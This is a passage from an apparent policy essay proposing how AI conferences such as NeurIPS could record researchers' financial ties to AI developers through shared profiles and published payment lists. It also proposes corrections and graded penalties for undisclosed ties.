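Auditors would find more if they had a record to check. Researchers' profiles on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, already carry over from one conference to the next. The conferences could jointly pay to add sections for grants, shares and free credits to these profiles. Authors would update one page instead of filling in several forms, and an organiser would notice if someone had declared a Larkspur grant at ICML but not at NeurIPS.

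The conferences would need to agree on definitions and on who could see private details, such as the value of someone's shares. NeurIPS already reserves the right to share submission and review records with sister organisations in integrity cases, even after publication. Routinely sharing financial details would go further and should require authors' consent.

A register would still omit anything its users don't enter. To fill those gaps, the developers would have to publish their own lists of the researchers they support, including amounts and free credits. This is the closest a conference could get to Open Payments without a law. The developers would bear the cost, which should be modest because they presumably know whom they pay.

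Conferences could require companies to publish such lists as a condition of having an exhibition stand. This rule would not apply to developers that didn't exhibit, and no outsider could confirm that a list was complete. Some companies might also leave and stop funding student travel. A sensible first step would be to require companies to list only grants, fees and credits above a few thousand dollars.

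Lists of payments would not reveal who saw a draft or chose the test questions. They would tell an organiser which speakers to ask.

### Corrections and penalties

Some ties will become known only after the meeting, as OpenAI's role in FrontierMath did after Epoch had announced the benchmark. A conference can then add a notice to the paper, the recording and the plain-language summary. This takes little effort and helps anyone who finds the work later, but it won't reach listeners who have already gone home and chosen a safety filter unless the conference also emails them.

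NeurIPS lets authors make minor changes to papers for a short time after the conference. Its code of ethics also allows it to investigate after publication, withdraw a paper's published status and impose sanctions at future meetings. It could use these powers against a speaker who deliberately hid a contract that let a developer rewrite the results.

The same penalties would be absurd for a student who forgot to disclose $50 of free credits. A correction is enough for an honest mistake, and harsh treatment would discourage people from reporting their own mistakes. The conference should publish in advance how it will treat honest mistakes differently, and people with no tie to the speaker's company or its rivals should decide each case.
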